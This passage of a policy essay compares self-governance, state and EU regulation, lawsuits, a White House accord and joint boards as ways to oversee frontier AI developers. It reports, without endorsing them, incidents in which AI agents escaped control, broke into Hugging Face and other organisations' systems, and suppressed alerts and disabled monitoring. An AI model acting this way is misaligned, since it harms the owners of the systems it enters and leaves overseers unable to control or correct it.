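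Shelving a flagship model costs a lot of money, so these decisions are better evidence of restraint than anything known about the Deployment Safety Board or the investors. But each pause followed an incident or an alarming test result. California was also investigating OpenAI that autumn, and a company that expects a lawsuit has good reason to be careful. An agent that ignores the limits of its task is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, so customers might not have wanted GPT-6.1 Astra anyway. It is hard to know whether the same managers would hold back a model that sold well, did what customers asked and posed a serious risk only to other people.

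Anthropic dropped its pledge in February and then paused some training in August, which suggests that a written pledge is a poor guide to what a company will do. This may reassure people about Anthropic, but it should worry anyone who relies on other companies' pledges.

### California turns promises into duties

Governments can make some of these promises enforceable. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the reasoning behind the law. Officials may lock in bad rules if they regulate too early, or leave people exposed if they wait. California therefore lets the companies design their own precautions, but makes them disclose the evidence and has public bodies check it.

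Under California's SB 53, developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and companies may not punish employees who report catastrophic risks, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months, according to the Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. A joint board with authority only over releases would learn less about internal use than California does.

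But if a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, it has a reason to promise less. Not For Private Gain accuses OpenAI of doing this. In May 2026 the company published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for Californian and European law, alongside the older *Preparedness Framework*. The older document requires OpenAI to stop developing a model that reaches critical capabilities and to work with outside evaluators. The newer one leaves out the duty to stop and says only that OpenAI "may solicit" outside views. Lawyers naturally keep a legally binding document short, and OpenAI has not withdrawn the older framework, but the fines apply to the weaker promises.

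Critics also doubt that California can tell when a developer breaks its word. The advocacy group ARI argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Singer and colleagues treat verification as half of the law's purpose, but they also want California to get better at assessing models and to make sure it hears about serious incidents. The two accounts are compatible, since California receives documents and can sue over them, but its officials don't work inside the companies.

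The Hugging Face attack exposed a large gap in SB 53. Jonathan Snow, a state homeland security official, told a hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical incident, and three of them require death, injury or a catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and only if the deception materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. LawAI thinks the attack may have met part of this definition, so Snow's answer is open to dispute. If he was right, SB 53 doesn't require a developer to tell the state when it loses control of hundreds of agents and they break into another company.

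OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway. It then asked California to toughen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, proposes requiring developers to send prompt written notice to any organisation whose protected systems their models break into. This requirement would be a real improvement and would cost little.

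### Illinois, New York and the European Union

Illinois passed a stricter law in July 2026. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, it covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Large developers will have to hire independent auditors every year to check whether they follow their frameworks. State officials will see the full reports, and the public will see a redacted summary. Developers will have to report critical incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days.

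These duties do not begin until 2028, about eighteen months after the governor signed the law. The auditors will also measure each company against its own framework, so a developer that promises little could pass easily.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and state legislators have already proposed a tougher successor. PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* describes a bill that would fine a developer up to $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones. It would also require annual outside audits and quarterly reports on research that AI systems carry out. A senior officer would have to sign to certify the company's filings, and is likely to ask more questions than a committee would.

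The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the approach the three states share, arguing that compulsory transparency is the right place to start because AI changes too fast for detailed rules. This is a fair argument against writing required tests into a statute, but it is less convincing against giving officials the power to stop a particular model, since they could use whatever tests were current.

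The European Commission comes closest to having that power. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which include all the leading ones. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the European market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. American developers have to comply if they want European customers, whether or not they agreed to the rules. The Commission does not appear to have fined a leading developer under these powers yet.

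### Are the fines large enough?

In the invented example of a $500 million release, the developer gains $250 million by releasing early instead of waiting. If a law forbade the early release, the penalties above would have very different effects.

A single $1 million fine in California would not deter the developer, even if it were certain to pay. For the fines to deter it, the attorney general would have to prove more than 250 violations. Under the proposed New York law, a first violation lasting the full 90 days would cost up to $90 million, which is still too little. A repeat offender would pay up to $270 million, which would be just enough if the state were certain to catch it.

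A European fine could be much larger. A developer with $40 billion in annual sales could have to pay $1.2 billion, which would deter it if it thought the chance of being fined was above 21%.

Outside Europe, then, the fines alone are too small to stop a valuable release. They may do more to make companies file honest reports, because honest reporting burdens a developer far less than a three-month delay.

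### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under older state laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances (activities that endanger a whole community). The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports his claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

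The complaint covers more than one attack. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though not all of these incidents were cyberattacks. The complaint also says that OpenAI's models reached non-public data on Australian government websites in June. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also cites OpenAI's own report that agents inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring.

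OpenAI replied that California had singled it out over a problem that every major AI company has found. It pointed to the reports it had published, its stronger safeguards and its cooperation with Bonta's office. No court has yet ruled on the claims. Anthropic and Meta models also broke into other organisations' systems, so OpenAI's complaint about unequal treatment has some merit. But similar failures at competitors don't show that OpenAI took reasonable care.

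California wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The state also seeks fines of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. These could be tiny for OpenAI. If the court counted 80 incidents once each against the company and its nonprofit parent, the two would pay $400,000 in total, though other ways of counting could produce a much larger sum. The order would matter more than the fines, because OpenAI would risk further penalties if it disobeyed, and it couldn't negotiate different terms as it could with a commercial partner.

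The state sued the OpenAI Foundation as well as the company. If courts hold overseers responsible for what they failed to prevent, members of a joint board will have a much stronger reason to ask awkward questions. They may also demand insurance or refuse to serve.

Partners also cannot issue a subpoena, which is a legal order to hand over evidence. Bonta's office served one on OpenAI in September, according to the Los Angeles Times, or in October, according to International Business Times UK. Even so, his office says OpenAI has not answered some of its detailed questions. A lawsuit may eventually force OpenAI to answer, but an evaluator already working inside the company could have looked for the answers in July.

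### The limits of one government

California can regulate only the companies and conduct its courts can reach. It can sue OpenAI, which has its headquarters in San Francisco, but it couldn't inspect a training run in China. The European Union reaches foreign companies through their European sales, so it has little power over a model that an American company uses only in the United States.

Governments also have trouble hiring people who understand the models, because the companies want them too. Six people who worked on *Trust but Verify* have since taken new jobs, including Michael Chen at the California agency that receives the incident reports, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar at Anthropic and Dean Ball at OpenAI.

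Governments act at very different speeds. The American government switched off Anthropic's Fable 5 overnight, but California took four months to sue over the Hugging Face attack, and the case may last for years. Legislation is slower still. A law that covers only a list of incidents will also miss new kinds until somebody amends the list, as California discovered.

A change of government or political mood can undo regulation. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how the federal government has actively opposed state laws on advanced AI because it fears they will hold back development. In December 2025, California Attorney General Bonta and other attorneys general opposed a suggestion by the Federal Communications Commission that it might override such laws (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, 2025). A contract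 between companies would survive an election, but the companies could end it in an afternoon, while repealing a statute takes a public vote.

Governments also have money at stake. AI companies and related businesses in California attracted $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, the Los Angeles Times reports. This helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. California still sued OpenAI, but depending on two companies for its surplus gives the state some of the same conflicting interests as an investor.

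The most common objection to national regulation is that a country that restrains its own developers will hand the lead to a rival. This is a serious objection to long compulsory delays but a weak one to disclosure rules, since a developer that files an incident report within 15 days loses almost no ground to China. National law can also slow every domestic competitor at once, which no company can do for itself. If all three companies in Gan's model were American, an American law could achieve the large reduction in risk that restraint by one of them couldn't, though a strong Chinese competitor would weaken the effect.

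OpenAI's Sam Altman and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have raised a different objection to holding models back. They argue that society becomes safer when many people can use AI and prepare for its dangers, much as better roads and seat belts made cars safer without stopping people from driving. The comparison makes sense for a chatbot people already use, but it does little to justify the Hugging Face attack, which came from models the public couldn't yet use or prepare for.

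### The White House accord

Some arrangements combine public authority with private control. One is the White House accord of September 2026, which President Trump signed with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It provides for outside auditors and committees of directors. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but nobody can enforce it in court.

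Meta's signature gives the accord one advantage over the standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning. The accord may already have had some effect. ITPro reports that when OpenAI announced its four outside assessors in November, the company said their work supported its commitments under the accord. But OpenAI had promised before the signing to admit evaluators, so the accord may only have given it another reason to do what it already planned.

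Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor and appoints its own directors, and none gains a say over another's models, so the accord should not be counted as joint oversight. The government mainly contributed a public ceremony.

A public promise may still have legal consequences. Bonta argues in his complaint that OpenAI's statements about safety were deceptive because its conduct didn't match them. If a court accepts that argument, a company that signs the accord and then ignores it could face a similar claim. That would make voluntary promises more valuable to the public but also encourage companies to keep them vague.

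### Private inspectors under public authority

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), written before Ball joined OpenAI, proposes a more ambitious mixture of private and government oversight. A government would authorise several private bodies to inspect AI developers, and each developer could choose whether to join one. If the body certified that a developer met a heightened standard of care, people couldn't sue that developer for harm its customers caused by misusing its models. They could still bring claims under civil rights and consumer protection law.

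Ball wants these bodies to oversee whole companies, because developers now change their models almost weekly and a rule about one model soon goes out of date. An inspector could therefore examine training methods and models that only the company's staff use. Ball expects a central regulator to adapt too slowly and thinks competing private bodies would discover better methods. These bodies could also pass safety information between developers, who might break antitrust law by exchanging it directly.

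A developer could weaken oversight by picking the most lenient body. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this, and the government could withdraw a lax inspector's authority. But officials would need to understand the technology well enough to recognise lax inspection, and Ball doubts that a regulator can keep that expertise up to date.

The protection from lawsuits in Ball's plan would also remove an incentive for caution. In the invented example, an incident costs outsiders $40 billion, and waiting cuts its probability by three percentage points. If the incident involved customers' misuse, and the developer expected courts to make it pay at least $8.3 billion of that harm, it would choose to wait even without a board or inspector. The plan would be an improvement only if the inspectors were stricter than the courts would have been, or if victims had little hope of collecting the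 money anyway. They might well fail to collect, because it is often hard to prove that a developer should pay for what a stranger did with its product.

The protection also would not have covered the Hugging Face attack, where the developer's own agents did the damage and no customer was involved. A developer worried mainly about accidents in its own laboratories would gain little by joining.

California's SB 813 resembles the first half of Ball's plan. It would create a process for designating independent organisations qualified to assess AI risks, and a companion bill, AB 1405, would set rules for the registration and independence of AI auditors. The legislature had passed both by September 2026, when Lehane announced OpenAI's support, but the governor had not yet made his decision. Lehane would prefer Congress to require such assessments nationally, with common standards for security and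 access. He also concedes that the leading developers, including OpenAI, "largely set their own rules".

A public list of qualified assessors would help a joint board, because the board could hire from it and the developer couldn't easily dismiss anyone it hired as incompetent or partisan.

### The three modes side by side

| | Self-governance | One government's law | Joint board |
|---|---|---|---|
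| Whom it binds | The company that wrote the rules | Every developer the law covers, willing or not | Only the parties that sign |
| What overseers can see | Potentially everything, if managers want to look | Required reports, and whatever a subpoena obtains | Whatever the agreement allows, at best including models and staff |
| Speed | Managers can stop work within hours | Overnight in an emergency, but usually months or years | Days, if the members know of the danger |
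| Penalty | Embarrassment, unless the law enforces the promise | Fines, court orders or loss of a market | Fines set by contract, which partners may waive |
| Protection of outsiders | Depends on the managers' own concern | Officials can act for the public, mostly within their borders | Only as far as the partners' interests or duties match the public's |
| Ease of exit | Managers can rewrite the policy | The developer has to leave the market or get the law changed | The parties can leave or agree to dissolve the board |

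Regulation by one government does best on most of these points, especially the two that matter most to outsiders, because a developer can't refuse to be regulated and can't buy an official's consent as openly as it could buy a partner's. Company managers know the most and act the fastest. A joint board has no single advantage as large as those of regulation or self-governance, so the case for one depends on what those two fail to do.

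### Where a joint board adds something

The clearest gap in existing regulation is the decision whether to release or use a particular model. California, New York and Illinois make developers publish frameworks and report incidents, but none requires permission before a release. The European Commission can order a model off the market, though usually after people have begun to use it. A joint board with a veto could block a model before its release, or stop the company's own staff from using it.

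A joint board could also include foreign governments. Britain can't regulate a training run in Texas, but it could have a vote on a board that reviews the run, if the United States and the developer agreed. That vote would also be useful if the American government itself were pressing for a risky model, because American regulation would then offer little protection.

Confidential access is a more doubtful advantage. A company's lawyers will limit what it tells a state that may sue it, and engineers might talk more freely to a board. But an attorney general could demand the board's records too. Companies will therefore ask for legal protection for what they disclose, and legislators should grant it sparingly, or companies will use the board to hide evidence.

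A joint board adds very little if it only checks once a year whether the developer has followed its own framework. Illinois will require large developers to pay independent auditors to do this from 2028, and the auditors will report to the state. A second review of the same documents would mostly create work. A committee that receives incident reports but can't act on them would also add very little, since California already has an agency that receives them.

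Industry standard-setting can do harm if politicians treat it as a reason to wait. In 2026 the White House left three leading developers to agree among themselves first, and by the end of November Congress had passed nothing. Lehane insists that industry standards should add to binding law, not replace it. This is somewhat credible because OpenAI endorsed four Californian bills in September, including some it had previously declined to support. But OpenAI also wants Congress to set a national standard, and a weak national law could replace stronger state laws. A company's position on a particular bill, with its fines and deadlines, is a better sign of its intentions than its position on regulation in general.

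Existing law could make a joint board stronger. SB 53 lets California fine a large developer that breaks its published framework. If a developer wrote into its framework that it would not release a model over the board's veto, ignoring the veto would probably be a violation, and the attorney general could sue even if the partner had sold its consent afterwards. The fine is now too small, and the developer could delete the clause, though it would have to do so publicly. Legislators could raise the fine and require the developer to keep the clause in force for any model the board was already reviewing.
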